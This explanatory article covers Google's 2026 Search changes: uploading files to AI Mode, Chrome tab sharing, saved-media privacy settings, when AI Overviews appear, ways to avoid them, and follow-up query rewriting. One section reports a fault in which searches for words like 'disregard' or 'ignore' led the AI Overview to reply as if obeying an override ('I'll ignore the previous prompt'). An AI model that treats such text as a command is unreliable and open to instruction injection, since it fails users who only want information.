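The help page gives instructions only for uploading images and PDFs, although Google promised in 2025 to support more file types, including files from Google Drive, and by May 2026 was advertising "files" in general. The page doesn't list a maximum file size or a separate minimum age for uploads, but users of AI Mode's experimental version in Search Labs must be at least 13. People with a work or school account may need an administrator to turn on access.

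Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* lists limits for the separate Gemini app of ten files per prompt and 100 MB for most files. Google publishes these numbers only for the app, so they may not apply to Search, although both products use Gemini models.

### Searching for something and searching with it

A user can attach a photo of a lamp to find that lamp or to give context for another request. If the question is "where can I buy this?", Search has to match the lamp to a product on a shop's page. Someone who asks "what colour rug would go with this?" already has the lamp and wants help choosing a rug.

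Mistakes are easier to notice when the user is searching for the object in an image. A user who is shown the wrong lamp can see the mistake. But if Search gets the lamp's colour wrong and recommends a rug to match, the user may not notice until the rug arrives.

Google's controls don't clearly distinguish uploading a file to AI Mode from uploading one to Google Lens. When the plus icon appeared on the desktop homepage in December 2025, the search bar already had a Lens icon that also let people upload a file. Android Authority's *Google Search has a subtle new way to push you toward AI* (2025) warned that the two icons might confuse less experienced users. Uploading a file through the plus icon opened AI Mode, but nothing around the icon mentioned AI Mode beforehand.

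### From a photo to several searches

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a neighbour's garden and asks which of the plants would grow in the shade. Google has described the process in three posts, and together they give roughly this sequence:

1. Gemini analyses the photo together with the typed question and decides which tools to use.
2. Lens identifies the objects in the photo, here the individual plants.
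3. AI Mode sends out several searches at once, some about the whole scene and some about single objects, such as how much light each plant needs.
4. Gemini reads the results and writes one answer, with links.

This is query fan-out with a picture as the starting point. Dounia Berrada, a senior engineering director at Google, compared the model to a brain that can see the image, and the visual search system to a library of billions of web results. Berrada said in the interview, *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026), that AI Mode was in effect doing a dozen searches in the time of one. Until recently, a person who liked an outfit in a photo had to search for the hat, the shoes and the jacket separately.

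The typed question affects which parts of the picture matter. If someone asks "where can I buy that bench?" about the same garden photo, the plants are irrelevant. Stein and Rincon (2025), in *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*, reported that the system also picks up secondary objects and small details, so the bench doesn't have to be the main subject. A user can also start without an upload, by searching for work outfits in text and then asking for more like "the second skirt", and AI Mode uses that picture for the next round of searches.

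Many image questions depend on reading text in the image, though Google doesn't describe this as a separate step. In one of Google's examples, AI Mode identifies every book on a shelf and looks for similar books with high ratings. Book spines are mostly text, so the system probably reads the titles as well as matching how the books look. Berrada also mentioned explaining a maths problem from a picture, which requires reading the problem.

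Step 2 is the weak point because every later step relies on the identification. If Lens mistakes one plant for another, the searches can return accurate advice about the wrong plant. The links would support that advice, so a user who checked them would notice the mistake only if they also compared the pictures of the plant.

### How Search uses a PDF

AI Mode analyses an attached PDF and cross-references its contents with relevant information from the web. Google's example is a student who uploads slides from a psychology lecture and asks questions that go beyond them. The slides show which theory the lecturer covered and in what terms, and web pages can supply a fuller explanation or a criticism that the lecturer left out.

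An attached file and the web can contain conflicting information. If a 2019 manual recommends a cleaning product that the manufacturer has since withdrawn, the web is more reliable. If a tenancy agreement requires two months' notice and most websites mention one, the answer should follow the agreement. Google hasn't explained how AI Mode resolves such conflicts, so users may want to ask which statements came from the file.

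PDFs also vary in how easy they are for software to read. One exported from a word processor usually contains text, but a scan may contain only pictures of pages, so software has to recognise the letters first. Tables and diagrams are harder to read because their meaning depends on position. Google's descriptions don't cover whether AI Mode reads every page of a long PDF or picks out passages that seem relevant. If it picks out passages, it could miss an exception on page 90 to a rule on page 4.

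### Video files and Search Live

Google has published the least about videos. The May announcement lists them as an input but doesn't give a maximum length or the devices that can upload them, and the AI Mode help page has no instructions for adding one. The Gemini app accepts videos of up to 2 GB and five minutes in total, or an hour for paid subscribers, but again Google doesn't extend those limits to Search.

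A video can show things a photo can't, such as a washing machine that starts shaking only when it spins. To diagnose the problem, the system would need to track changes over time and perhaps process the sound. Google hasn't explained whether Search analyses the whole recording or only a sample of still frames. If it uses a sample, it could miss a fault that lasts half a second.

Search Live lets the user talk with AI Mode about a live camera view instead of uploading a recording. The user opens Lens in the Google app, taps the Live icon and points the camera at something. If the first view is unclear, the user can move closer or turn the object around while the conversation continues, whereas someone who uploads a video has to choose what to film before knowing what the system will need. Google began releasing the camera version to American testers on phones in summer 2025.

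Chrome may offer another way to ask about a video. Google's *A new way to explore the web with AI Mode in Chrome* reports that early testers liked being able to get help with a long video without switching tabs. The post doesn't make clear whether AI Mode analysed the video's images or relied on text such as captions.

### What Chrome shares from a tab

That post, from April 2026, announced tab sharing in the United States, on computers and phones. A user opens a new tab in Chrome, taps the plus menu and chooses from recent tabs, and can combine these with images and PDFs. Someone with several hiking sites open could ask for similar trails in another region that suit children. On a computer, clicking a link in AI Mode opens the page beside the conversation, so a person looking at a coffee maker can ask "How easy is this to clean?" without naming the model.

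In August, AI Mode reached Chrome's address bar in the United Kingdom, with the ability to use open tabs as context (Cubbins, 2026, *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK*). Google's *Use AI to search & ask about your tabs* still says that AI Mode in Chrome isn't available to everyone or on every device, and it doesn't give a maximum number of tabs. Google allows up to ten extra tabs in Gemini in Chrome, a different assistant with its own button.

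In *Chrome Now Warns Users When AI Mode Shares Tab Content With Google*, Venkat found a notice in Canary, Chrome's early test version, explaining that Chrome sends Google both the address and the contents of a shared tab. This matters most for pages behind a login. Google's search crawler can't open someone's bank statement, but that person would send Google its contents by sharing the tab.

In a test described in Digital Citizen's *Chrome AI Mode can now use open tabs for answers and suggestions*, the short prompt "solve question number 3" produced a full answer from the open page. Each shared page then stayed in a "Shared" panel for the rest of the session. This is convenient for comparing three pages, but someone who changes the subject may forget that the earlier ones are still there.

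Google has also tested sharing tabs automatically. Windows Report's *Chrome lets Google AI Mode automatically access open tabs* described a switch in Chrome Canary, off by default, that lets AI Mode use relevant tabs from the current window in every conversation. Users could also list sites that Chrome should never share, but a conversation already using a listed site could take up to 30 minutes to stop referring to it.

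### A dishwasher, its manual and a spare part

Google promised in its list of I/O announcements that Search "reasons across them all" when people combine inputs. Suppose, for example, that a dishwasher stops mid-cycle and displays the code E8. Its owner might photograph the display, add the manual as a PDF, share a Chrome tab in which a shop is selling a drain pump for £38, and type, "What's wrong with it, and would this part fix it?"

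| Input | How it narrows the search | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | Gives the code, E8 | Glare hides part of the 8, which then looks like a 6 |
| PDF manual | Gives this manufacturer's meaning for E8 | The manual covers several models, and AI Mode uses the wrong column |
| Shop page | Gives the exact part, its price and the models it fits | The page lists a similar model number, and AI Mode treats it as a match |
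| Typed question | Asks for a cause and a decision about the part | "This part" could mean a part in the manual |

Without the manual, a web search for "dishwasher E8" could return results for other brands, where the code may mean something else. Suppose this manual defines E8 as a drainage fault, with instructions to clean the filter before calling a repairer. AI Mode might then search for common causes of drainage faults in that model, how to clean its filter and whether the pump on the shop's page fits. A good answer would be to clean the filter first and buy the pump only if the fault returns.

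Suppose the system misreads the code as E6, which in this manual means a heating fault. It could then quote the manual correctly, find good web pages about heating elements and tell the owner that the pump won't help. The owner would get the wrong diagnosis even if every step after the misreading was right.

The shop page could cause a different mistake. Its description is meant to sell the pump and may say that the part "fixes E8 errors". That may be true of some E8 errors, but it doesn't show that this pump has failed. AI Mode has to take the part number and price from the page without treating its sales claims as a diagnosis.

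The owner can prevent several of these errors by typing the code and the full model number as well as attaching the photo. The answer then depends less on the photo, and AI Mode may detect a mismatch between the photo and the text.

### How well the systems read attachments

Google gave no accuracy figures for images, documents or videos when it announced the box. Its examples and Digital Citizen's trial show that the features can work, but a few successes aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

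Google has been more open about weaknesses in another product. *Limits and limitations with AI in automations* says generative models have known difficulty reading analogue measuring devices, counting objects, and extracting information from rotated, blurred or low-resolution images. Small pictures in PDFs are also more likely to cause problems. The page isn't about Search, and newer models may handle some of these tasks better, but it is still sensible to check answers that depend on them, especially after photographing a gas meter or uploading a manual with many small diagrams.

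A useful test of Search would score how accurately it reads an attachment separately from how well it answers the question. In the dishwasher example, testers could record separately whether the system read the code E8 correctly, found the right line in the manual and gave the right advice. With a single score, they couldn't tell a reading error from a bad web source, and they might give full marks to an answer that misread the code but happened to recommend cleaning the filter.

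### What happens to an uploaded file

Android Authority (2026) reported on 27 May, eight days after Google announced the box, that Google was changing how people control their saved searches. A new setting called Search Services History covers Search, Maps, Translate and several other services for signed-in users. Its "Save media" checkbox controls whether Google keeps the images, files, audio and video they use. Google is introducing the settings gradually, and the older Web & App Activity setting applies to each account until the new ones arrive.

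Under the older system, people chose separately whether to save the images they searched with, and Google's *Manage your Visual Search History in your Web & App Activity* describes this setting as off by default. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the new history setting instead copies the person's latest choice for Web & App Activity, a much broader setting. Someone who had never turned on image saving could therefore find it on after the change. In June, 9to5Google's *New Google Search setting saves images and audio you upload* described a pop-up telling users that Google now saved uploaded images and audio, with a way to turn this off.

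With both settings on, Google saves uploaded images and files to the person's account along with their questions and AI Mode's answers. Min (2026) reported in *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?* that users can have saved data deleted automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months. They can also delete it themselves or keep it indefinitely.

Google may use saved media to train its AI models. It first disconnects the media from the user's account and applies filters intended to remove identifying details. Google can keep training data for up to four years, and deleting the original file doesn't shorten that period if Google has already selected it for training.

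According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, trained reviewers, including some who work for outside companies, may read people's searches and the AI's responses. Google promises to ask permission before sharing uploaded media with those companies to improve its models. It doesn't make the same promise about the AI's responses, which can repeat much of what was in an uploaded file.

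Unticking "Save media" gives only partial protection. Google stops adding new uploads to the person's history and won't train generative models on them unless the person sends feedback. It still processes each file to answer the question, and may use it to keep its services safe. It also continues to save typed questions and AI answers in the history. If someone uploads a medical letter and asks for a summary, the history will include the summary, with the diagnosis in it. Keeping the summary out also requires turning off Search Services History. Neither change removes older uploads, which Google can keep using until the person deletes them.

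Feedback on an AI Mode response includes the latest query and its results, so it is better not to rate an answer about a private document. Google also warns that anyone with the link to a shared answer can scroll through the whole conversation and pass the link on.

### Tabs, workplaces and schools

Google promises stronger privacy protections for shared tabs than for uploads. It says it keeps screenshots and PDF captures only for the session, and doesn't use raw page data for human review, advertising, personalisation or training. But it keeps the titles and addresses of shared tabs for some months so that people can return to a conversation. A title alone can reveal sensitive information, as "Redundancy plan, second draft" would.

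The promise covers raw page data, but Search Services History includes AI responses and information from sites that people browse with AI Mode in Chrome. An answer that quotes a private page could therefore stay in the history after Google discards the screenshot. Google's help pages don't address that case directly, so it is safer to assume that the rules for other AI responses apply.

Employers have a further reason for caution, because Google's guarantees to businesses about how Chrome's built-in AI features use their data don't cover AI Mode or Lens, which have their own terms. Administrators can control access to both through a Chrome policy. The Gemini tools in Google Workspace, the company's office software, offer firmer protection. Google doesn't let people review customers' content, or use it to train models outside the customer's organisation, without permission. An employee could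 therefore get similar summaries of a contract from Workspace and AI Mode, even though very different rules apply to the data.

Google doesn't train generative models on Search history from school and university accounts, but it can still save students' uploads to their accounts when "Save media" is on. Google scheduled the new settings for these accounts from November 2026, but not until 2027 in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, according to *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*.

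People can ask many questions about a confidential document without attaching it. For example, an employee can ask what an indemnity clause usually does without uploading the contract or naming the supplier. If the exact wording matters, the employee can use a tool their employer has approved for confidential files.

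## How Search picks the kind of answer, and how far users can choose

Google presented the new box as a way for users to search without first choosing between ordinary search and AI search. That is accurate for typed questions, but the box can still lead to either of two different pages.

At a press briefing the day before I/O, covered by VentureBeat, Liz Reid called the box "an upgrade of our traditional search box" and said its results therefore go to main search, not AI Mode. techyes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026) reproduces an interview in which Robby Stein told The Verge that people who ask a natural-language question will "reliably" see an AI Overview. According to the same article, attaching a document, photo, video or Chrome tab takes the user straight into AI Mode.

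| What the user does | Page that opens | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Types a few keywords and presses Enter | Results page | Sometimes, as an AI Overview |
| Types a natural-language question | Results page | "Reliably", as an AI Overview |
| Adds an attachment | AI Mode | Usually, as the main response |
| Clicks the AI Mode button | AI Mode | Usually, as the main response |
| Asks a follow-up under an AI Overview | AI Mode | Usually, as the main response |
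| Selects the Web filter | List of web pages | Typically none |

Attaching a photo takes the user to AI Mode, so people may choose that mode without realising it. They get a written answer first, with links, and never see the ordinary results page. This fits poorly with a Google spokesperson's promise to TechRadar that people would get a range of results "no matter what you ask".

People can also still choose AI Mode themselves. Lance Ulanoff saw no AI Mode button in Google's demonstration video, but 9to5Google listed one among the shortcuts under the box. In November, Google turned the homepage button into a switch.

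### Reid's case for a single starting point

Reid said at the briefing that some power users had sought out AI Mode, but that most people "don't actually want to have to think about" which kind of page they need. They can use the box they already know and let Google's systems choose. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, a summary of an interview from April 2026, Reid calls it a "myth that people want AI or the web" and says they want both together.

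Google's research gives this some support, since its testers in 2025 liked AI Overviews but couldn't tell when one would appear. Yet in the April interview Reid also described people who choose sensibly between Google's tools. They tend to start on the results page when they want a particular website, use AI Mode for long, complicated questions, and open the Gemini app for help with writing. They may be the power users Reid had in mind in May, though Google hasn't said how many there are.

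Even if Reid is right about most users, someone who finds it tiresome to choose between AI and links at every search could still be glad to choose once in a setting. Reid's argument supports having a sensible default, but it doesn't explain why users can't turn it off.

### Claims that AI Mode became the default and links disappeared

The belief that AI Mode would take over Search predates the new box. In 2025, a user on X asked Google to make AI Mode the default, and Logan Kilpatrick, a lead product manager at the company, replied "Soon." Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode may become the default Google Search experience “soon”* reported the exchange and then added a correction from Stein, who "wouldn't read too much into this" and said Google was trying to make AI Mode easy to reach for those who wanted it.

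Under the May 2026 redesign, users would still get a list of results and potentially an AI summary, with a new follow-up box directly below the summary, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the day of the announcement. Several other outlets that month described the redesign as though Google had already replaced the list. On Point told listeners that "Google is killing the link", and The Next Web's *DuckDuckGo installs jumped 18% after Google killed the blue links* reported a plan to replace the traditional list with AI tools.

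AI Mode got a new default model that day, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is easy to confuse with AI Mode itself becoming the default. The follow-up box may have added to the confusion, since it let people open AI Mode from the ordinary results page.

The exaggerated reports reflect a reasonable worry. An AI Overview pushes the links down, and Ulanoff wondered whether scrolling past a good summary might come to seem pointless. If most people stopped scrolling, Google could one day drop the list of links on the grounds that nobody used it. That is a prediction, though, and as of late November pressing Enter still brought up ordinary results.

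### When an AI Overview appears

Google has explained in some detail what it wants from AI Overviews, but not the rule that triggers one. Reid gave the fullest account in the same April interview with Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, about four weeks before the new box came out.

Tracy Alloway, one of the hosts, had noticed that a search for "Corgi" returned links to the American Kennel Club and a Reddit forum, while "What is a Corgi?" returned an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, Reid said the system learns from "user signals" when a summary adds value, much as it learned when to show the weather or local businesses. Reid said question marks often come with requests for an explanation, but the question mark itself was not responsible for the difference. PPC Land guesses that most people who type "Corgi" want pictures or breed pages, so a summary would get in their way.

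Reid also said that better models have let Google meet its quality standard in more cases. AI Overviews could therefore become more common without any change to the box. Someone who sees more of them after May 2026 can't tell whether the cause is a better model, longer questions, or a new rule.

Learning from behaviour works less well when people type the same thing for different reasons. Reid's example was "falafel", which could be a request for a definition, a recipe, a restaurant or nutritional information. The system can learn what most people want from that word and still give the wrong page to everyone else. The other host, Joe Weisenthal, similarly complained that searching for the name of someone who has just been in the news brings up ten articles from the past day and nothing about who the person is. Reid said some users now turn to AI Mode or AI Overviews for this, because "tell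 me about this person" is much clearer than a bare name.

User signals are also hard to interpret. People who read a summary and leave without clicking may have found what they needed, believed something false, or given up. Google hasn't explained how it tells these cases apart. Nor has it listed the signals, their weights, or the level of confidence the system requires. It also hasn't said whether accepting one of the new AI query suggestions makes an AI Overview more likely.

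Stein's "reliably" sounds stronger than anything Reid said in April. It most naturally means that phrasing a search as a question makes a summary very likely, though neither executive gave a figure. It can't mean "always" unless Google has dropped the exceptions it described in 2025, such as highly sensitive topics.

#### How often people see one

Google's count of 2.5 billion monthly users doesn't measure what share of searches show an AI Overview, and Google didn't give that share in May. Outside estimates depend heavily on which searches they include. Suppose a research firm tracks five questions that bring up an AI Overview and five website names that don't. It would report a frequency of 50%. But if people type the website names nine times as often as the questions, only 10% of actual searches show an AI Overview. Adding questions to the list would raise the firm's figure even if Google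 had changed nothing.

PPC Land cites research on 10 million results pages in which 8.64% of AI Overviews appeared somewhere other than the first position, and suggests this shows that quality controls limit the feature. But the percentage covers only pages that had an AI Overview, so it measures where the summaries appear, not how often.

To find out what the box changed, researchers would need a record of the same people's searches from before and after 19 May. They would also have to compare similarly worded queries, since longer questions alone would raise the frequency.

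### The "disregard" fault

On 22 May 2026, three days after the announcement, people noticed that when they searched Google for "disregard", the AI Overview responded to the word as an order instead of defining it. Someone who searches for a single word like this usually wants the definition, and Search normally puts one at the top.

MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* reports the reply "Understood. Message disregarded," while Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reports "Understood! I’ll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Android Authority found the same problem with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget", and MacRumors found it with "stop". Most other words still brought up definitions.

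A large blank area below the short reply pushed the useful results down the page. MacRumors had to scroll past it to reach Merriam-Webster's definition, though the gap was smaller on phones. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that some users also had to get past a group of news articles about the fault. Several of Engadget's staff reproduced the problem. In Chrome's Incognito mode, which doesn't use the browser's saved history, Google gave the definition on one attempt and the faulty AI Overview on another. The same search could therefore produce either result, and personal history probably wasn't the cause.

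That afternoon, a Google spokesperson said AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would roll out soon. The company also told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the Search changes announced at I/O.

That is plausible, because AI Overviews had existed for two years and the new box doesn't generate them. But the timing made people suspicious, and Google offered no evidence beyond the statement. A screenshot of the same reply from before 19 May would have supported Google's account. Without one, we can't rule out that a change Google made to AI Overviews that same week, separate from the new box, caused the fault.

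#### Lookups and instructions in one field

Whatever caused it, the fault shows a problem with using one field for everything. Someone who types "disregard" into a search engine normally wants to look the word up, but the same word sent as a message to a chatbot is normally a command. Because the text is the same in both cases, the software has to infer from something else which one the user meant.

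"Disregard" is ambiguous in a more basic way than "falafel". All four meanings of "falafel" are things to search for, and a wrong guess still gives the user a page about falafel. With "disregard", the software must first determine whether the user wants information at all, and when it gets that wrong, the answer contains nothing about the word.

Google wants people to use the new box for instructions as well as lookups, so Search can't solve this by treating every entry as a lookup, which is roughly what people expected of the old box. People can ask the new box to compare two phones or summarise an attached file. If a long question about Lisbon includes "Ignore hotels with a bar", the system is supposed to follow that instruction, but it has to define "ignore" when the word appears alone.

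People often clarify an ambiguous search by adding a word, but when Android Authority added "definition", it didn't help. One possible reason is that "disregard definition" can also be read as an order to disregard a definition. "What does disregard mean?" is harder to misread. But people shouldn't have to work out which phrasing a language model will interpret correctly just to look up a word, and Reid's reason for the design was to spare them that kind of thought.

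Google could reduce such errors by checking whether a query is a single dictionary word before a model generates an answer. This would handle "disregard" but not every case. A user who types "translate" might want a definition or might be starting a request, and one who pastes in an email that ends "please ignore my last message" probably wants help with the email.

### Ways to avoid AI answers

Google offers no way to turn off the new box, which GBH reported would be the same for all users. It also offers no permanent way to turn off AI Overviews. Bonggolto (2026) noted this in June in *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results*, and it was still true in November, when Tangermann (2026) criticized it in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*.

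People use two main workarounds, and Corbett (2026) tried both in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*. The first is to add "-ai" to the end of a search. The minus sign excludes results containing the term that follows it, and Corbett found that adding "-ai" also reliably removes the AI Overview. However, the user has to type it every time, and it is unsuitable for searches about AI. It may also remove useful pages that happen to mention AI, such as a review of a camera with an AI focusing mode.

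The Web filter typically leaves only links to web pages. It sits beside Images and News on the results page, sometimes under "More". Chrome users can apply it to all Google searches typed into the address bar by creating a custom search engine that adds the code "udm=14" to each search and setting that engine as the default.

Corbett lost several older features besides AI Overviews by doing this. The Web filter leaves out top stories and the fact boxes that Google draws from its Knowledge Graph, Chrome's suggestions became much more limited, and the address bar stopped working as a calculator. The setting covers only the address bar, so a search from Google's homepage should still open the usual results page, and it has no effect on devices where the person hasn't set it up.

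Two official controls are less useful here than their names suggest. Google announced on 30 November, in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), that people could opt out of AI training while keeping their search history. This changes what Google does with their data afterwards, but they still get AI answers. The opt-out described in Southern's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026) is for businesses that run websites, not for people searching.

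#### Schools that don't want AI

The lack of an off switch became a political issue in the United States in November because of a policy for schools. In August, Google had angered many parents and teachers by turning on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils. On 3 November it reversed that default and said Gemini and Search would both be "entirely off" for pupils' school accounts until administrators turned them on (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*).

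Administrators can allow or block each product separately, so a school can allow Search and leave Gemini off. But Search comes with its AI features, so a school that wants no AI has to give up Search too, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Google will cut off search access for students*. New York and Los Angeles, which have the country's two largest school districts, had already temporarily banned generative AI tools in elementary and middle schools.

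Google said the policy gave schools "more choice, not less" and promised that AI Mode and AI Overviews would guide pupils through problems step by step instead of handing them answers. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused the company of "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". By 1 December, opposition was still growing among district leaders and policymakers, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*

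Administrators gained control over each product, and pupils now get Gemini only if their school decides they should. But administrators can't choose Search without AI, the option many schools were asking for. Google's reason is that Search and AI are now integrated. That can't be a technical obstacle to offering a plain list of results, because the Web filter already provides one. An academic writing in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) also considers it technically possible to disable the AI answers. Google may have good reasons not to offer schools a separate version, such as the cost of maintaining it or a belief that guided answers help pupils learn, but it could still choose to offer one.

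### Control over the page and control over the answer

Carolina Milanesi, an independent technology analyst, raised a different objection when the box came out. Milanesi told GBH that with a list of results, "I feel that I'm in control as to which answer I take", but that this would be "less so going forward". For example, someone who asks an AI system to find a pair of Jordans may not know whether it compared shops carefully or picked one that had paid to appear.

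Reid's point that most people don't want to choose doesn't really answer Milanesi's concern, because Reid is talking about which page to use and Milanesi about which source to trust. Someone can be happy to let Google pick the page and still want to compare six shops on it. The results page allows both, since the list is still there under the summary. Milanesi's concern applies much more to AI Mode, where the model selects the sources before the user sees anything, and to agents that shop on the user's behalf.

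Users can skip the first result in a ranked list and try the fourth, but to look beyond a written answer, they have to notice that the model left something out. A defender of the new design could reply that people never had as much control as they felt, since Google's ranking already determined which ten shops came first and few users could have explained why. Sarah T. Roberts agrees that the old system was opaque but expects AI to make it "even more difficult to unpack".

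Surveys suggest that many people would choose the kind of answer they get if they could. Taylor (2026), in *Why Users Are Fleeing To AI-Free Search*, reports that 57% prefer traditional search for important topics. This doesn't directly contradict Reid, because people can prefer links for a medical question and still not want to pick a mode for every search. But it suggests that the best page depends on how much the answer matters to the user, and a short query may reveal very little about that. Google could test Reid's claim by giving a random group of users a permanent switch for AI Overviews and counting how many turned them off and left them off.

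### What DuckDuckGo's figures show

Some people responded to the redesign by trying another search engine. The most widely reported evidence comes from DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused competitor that lets users turn off its AI features and also runs a "No AI" search page without AI answers or chat. DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, accused Google of "force-feeding AI with no way to opt out".

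The figures are DuckDuckGo's own. It reported that US installs of its app from 20 to 25 May were up an average of 18% on the previous week, with a peak of 30% on Monday 25 May, Memorial Day. The Next Web gives the weekly growth on Apple devices as 33%, with almost 70% on the best day. DuckDuckGo later gave CNET a figure of 21% for 20 to 26 May, according to Tom's Guide's *Traffic triples to DuckDuckGo ‘No AI’ Search*.

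Visits to DuckDuckGo's No AI page grew faster, rising an average of 23% in the first week. PC Gamer's *Traffic to DuckDuckGo's proudly 'No AI' search page has tripled* quotes a later post in which the company announced that visits had tripled. MacRumors's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026) reports, citing the company, that traffic reached three times its earlier level on 28 May and had averaged about 84% above the baseline since 19 May.

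The timing makes the cause harder to identify. If adding a single day raised average install growth from 18% to 21%, growth on 26 May must have been close to 40%, higher than on any earlier day. TechCrunch published a story about DuckDuckGo's growth that same day. Visits to the No AI page tripled after that story, more than a week after I/O. Some of the new visitors may have been reacting to Google's redesign as it reached more people, and others may have read about an AI-free search page and wanted to see it.

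None of these figures shows how many people left Google. DuckDuckGo gave percentages without the underlying numbers, so an 18% rise could mean a few hundred extra installs a day or many thousands. One person may install the app on two devices, or install it and never open it again. DuckDuckGo was also promoting browser extensions that make the No AI page the default, so one person who installed an extension could add a visit with every search.

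People often use more than one search tool, so a regular DuckDuckGo user may still use Google. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports an estimate from the analytics company Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. DuckDuckGo has roughly 3% of the US search market, so even a large increase in its use could be too small to notice in Google's total. Measuring how many people have left Google would require following the same people for several months and counting those whose Google searches fell while their searches elsewhere rose.

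## How a follow-up question moves from an AI Overview into AI Mode

A user who starts on the ordinary results page can move into AI Mode by asking a follow-up question. Google added this option first on phones and then, on 19 May, on desktop computers.

### From the first test to the worldwide release

Robby Stein announced the phone test on 1 December 2025. According to PPC Land, an "Ask Anything" button appeared at the bottom of an AI Overview after the user tapped "Show More". Google's *Just ask anything* announced the worldwide phone release in January 2026, along with Gemini 3 as the new default model for AI Overviews worldwide. AI Mode had received Gemini 3 models at the end of 2025 (9to5Google, 2026), so the AI Overview and the follow-up answer came from the same generation of models.

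That may have changed on 19 May, when Google moved AI Mode to Gemini 3.5 Flash but didn't mention a new model for AI Overviews. By August, sources disagreed about which model most people were getting even within AI Mode. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) reported that some people who had tested the model menu, including Glenn Gabe, believed the default was a lighter version, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If a follow-up answer contradicts the AI Overview, the user can't easily tell whether the cause is new information or a different model.

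### What the user sees

The basic sequence has four steps:

1. The user types a question and presses Enter, and the results page opens with the first part of an AI Overview at the top.
2. The user selects "Show more" to read the rest.
3. An "Ask anything" field appears.
4. The user types a follow-up there, and AI Mode answers it.

When Google released the feature in January, tapping "Show more" on a phone opened a new layer on top of the search results, and users had to tap a small X in the corner to get back to them, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* showed. 9to5Google described this layer as AI Mode's chat interface. On desktop, the follow-up field appears within the results page, and AI Mode opens when the user sends a question.

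### Turning a follow-up into a complete question

"Which of those is cheaper?" is almost useless as a search without the earlier questions, answers and attachments, because it doesn't name anything to compare. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) identifies anaphora and ellipsis as two common difficulties. Anaphora is the use of words such as "those" or "it" to refer to something earlier. Ellipsis is leaving out words that the listener can fill in, as in "And in winter?"

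The usual solution is query rewriting. A model reads the conversation and writes a new query that makes sense by itself, so the search engine can handle it like any other.

Rewriting can greatly improve the search. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on conversations that often change topic. A keyword search system given the unchanged follow-ups put the right passage in its top ten results only 4% of the time. The figure was almost 60% with their best rewriting method, which uses the passages from the first search and can then try different wording. Before training, the small model behind that method reached only 5.7% with a single rewrite, so a poor rewrite may be little better than none.

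Google has confirmed only parts of this process for AI Mode.

| Step | What Google has confirmed |
|---|---|
| AI Mode keeps the context of the AI Overview | Yes, in January and again in May |
| The system rewrites the follow-up as a complete query | No, though this is a standard method |
| AI Mode searches again before answering | Yes for AI Mode in general, but not for every follow-up |
| The links change | Yes, and Google says they become more relevant |

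Google also hasn't explained how much of the AI Overview it passes on. AI Mode might receive the whole summary with its links, or only a shortened version.

### Three questions about hobs

Suppose someone is replacing a hob, or cooktop, and asks three questions. This is how a system that rewrites queries might handle them.

| | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
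| User types | "What's the difference between an induction hob and a ceramic hob?" | "Which of those is cheaper?" | "Would my copper pans work on it?" |
| Complete query | The same | "Is an induction hob or a ceramic hob cheaper to buy?" | "Do copper pans work on a ceramic hob?" |
| Carried over | Nothing | The two types of hob | The ceramic hob, from the second answer |
| Searched afresh | How each type works | Current prices | Which pans suit a ceramic hob |
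| Likely links | Buying guides | Shops and price comparisons | Advice from makers of pans and hobs |

The second rewrite adds something the user didn't say. "Cheaper" could mean cheaper to buy or cheaper to run, and the answers may differ, because ceramic hobs usually cost less to buy while induction hobs usually use less electricity. The rewritten query has to specify one meaning or cover both.

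In the third question, "it" refers to something in AI Mode's answer, since the user never typed that the ceramic hob was the cheaper one. AI Mode therefore has to keep track of its earlier answers as well as the user's questions, and a mistake in those answers can carry over into the third search.

### Context, saved history and personal data

AI Mode keeps context within one conversation. According to Google's help page, people can use AI Mode without saved history, but they can't return to a conversation later and pick up where they left off.

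Moving from an AI Overview to AI Mode can leave two entries in that history, one for the original search and one for the move to AI Mode, according to Google's *Use AI Mode in Chrome*. Deleting a search from AI Mode's history doesn't remove it from Search history, so someone who wants to erase a question about a medical symptom needs to delete it from both.

Saved activity can also affect answers in new conversations. Google's *“AI Mode” in Search Labs* describes an experimental version of AI Mode that personalises responses for adults in the United States who have turned on both Web & App Activity and Search personalisation.

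Personal Intelligence draws on a third kind of information, from the user's other Google apps. In May, Google extended it to nearly 200 countries and territories without requiring a subscription. Users choose whether to connect each app, and they can ask a follow-up without connecting any.

If the person buying a hob asks "Will it fit my kitchen?", context can supply the type of hob. Saved history might include last month's search for 60-centimetre hobs, and a connected Gmail account might hold an email from the kitchen fitter with the exact measurements. The answer could be most useful if AI Mode had all three, but it would also draw on much more of the user's private information.

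### When an early answer is wrong

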